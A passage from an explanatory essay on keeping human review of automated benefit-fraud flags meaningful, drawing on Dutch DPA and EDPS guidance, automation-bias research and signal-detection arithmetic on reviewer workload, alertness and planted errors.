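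The order of the queue then determines who gets one of those readings. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a list sorted alphabetically by town, where someone from Amsterdam is more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer. Every claim in the invented office's queue has the same score, so it would be fairer to pick at random, or to start with the people who would suffer most if their payments stopped.

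Time pressure can also have legal consequences. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), a letter to the Dutch tax administration, the Dutch authority says that a decision may count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hampers the employee who reviews it. It cites the final version of its guidance, published in July 2025. The tax administration reported human involvement in over three-quarters of its more than 100 tools for selecting cases, and the authority told it to find out whether that involvement was meaningful.

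According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final guidance also calls for manageable workloads and monitoring of override rates. The authority's draft set no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. The EDPS checklist is more concrete and includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during reviews, and breaks after demanding decisions. A maximum helps only if the office bases it on how long a file takes to read. Basing it on the size of the queue would give each reviewer 200 claims.

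### Errors that seldom come up

Besides lack of time, automation bias can make people miss a model's mistakes. In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished two kinds of error that this bias can cause. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system didn't point it out, such as an undeclared job on a claim with no flag. An error of commission is following the system when other evidence contradicts it, such as stopping a payment even though the payslips match. Parasuraman and Manzey found both kinds among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent them. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, which supports the EDPS's advice to keep reviewers free of other duties.

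The mammography experiment mentioned earlier, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), suggests how large the effect can be. The radiologists first read 10 mammograms with correct suggested ratings, then 40 more, of which 12 had wrong suggestions. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Some of the gap arises because correct suggestions helped, so the gap overstates the harm from wrong ones. The first ten correct suggestions may also have made the radiologists less watchful, but the experiment didn't vary this, so its effect is unknown.

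In that experiment, 30 per cent of the suggestions in the second set were wrong, about the same as the benefits office's share of wrong flags. With a better model, a reviewer can reasonably accept more suggestions and so catch a smaller share of the mistakes, even if she remains as alert and skilled as before.

To see why, take a caseworker with a d′ of 2.56, like the two good reviewers in the earlier example, who tries to make as few mistakes as possible in total. If wrong flags are common, she can override on fairly modest evidence. If only one flag in 100 is wrong, most claims that look slightly odd will still contain an error, so she should demand much stronger evidence before she clears one. The same normal curves that define d′ give these results:

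| Wrong flags per 1,000 | Share she catches | Wrong flags she misses |
|---|---|---|
| 290 | 82% | 51 |
| 50 | 55% | 22 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 |

Claimants are still better off with the new model, because 7 people wrongly lose their payments instead of 51. But the office can't assume that a caseworker who caught four in five of the old model's mistakes will catch the same share of the new one's, so it has to test her again whenever the model improves.

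Her overall accuracy won't show the change. On the dogs' X-rays, where only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present, someone who answered "no" to everything would have been more accurate overall than both groups of radiologists.

Regulators suggest several ways to keep reviewers alert. The EDPS recommends rotating them between tasks and regularly testing how well they decide without the system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests asking control questions, adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, and varying how the output appears. The last idea is the riskiest because, as the authority itself warns, presentation can change the decision. Two claimants with identical facts might get different decisions if the reviewer sees a number for one and a description for the other.

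Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert, because they make wrong flags more common, but they can lead reviewers to override more correct flags too. Suppose the office adds 50 false flags to 1,000 real ones, 10 of which are wrong. If the caseworker adjusts to the new mix, she will catch about 6 of the 10 real mistakes instead of 3, but she will also wrongly clear about 9 claims that contain errors instead of 1. Planting errors is then worthwhile only if a wrongful stop is roughly three times as bad as a wrong payment. The EDPS recommends planting errors only where this doesn't harm reviewers' performance, so an office should count both the extra correct overrides and the extra wrong ones.
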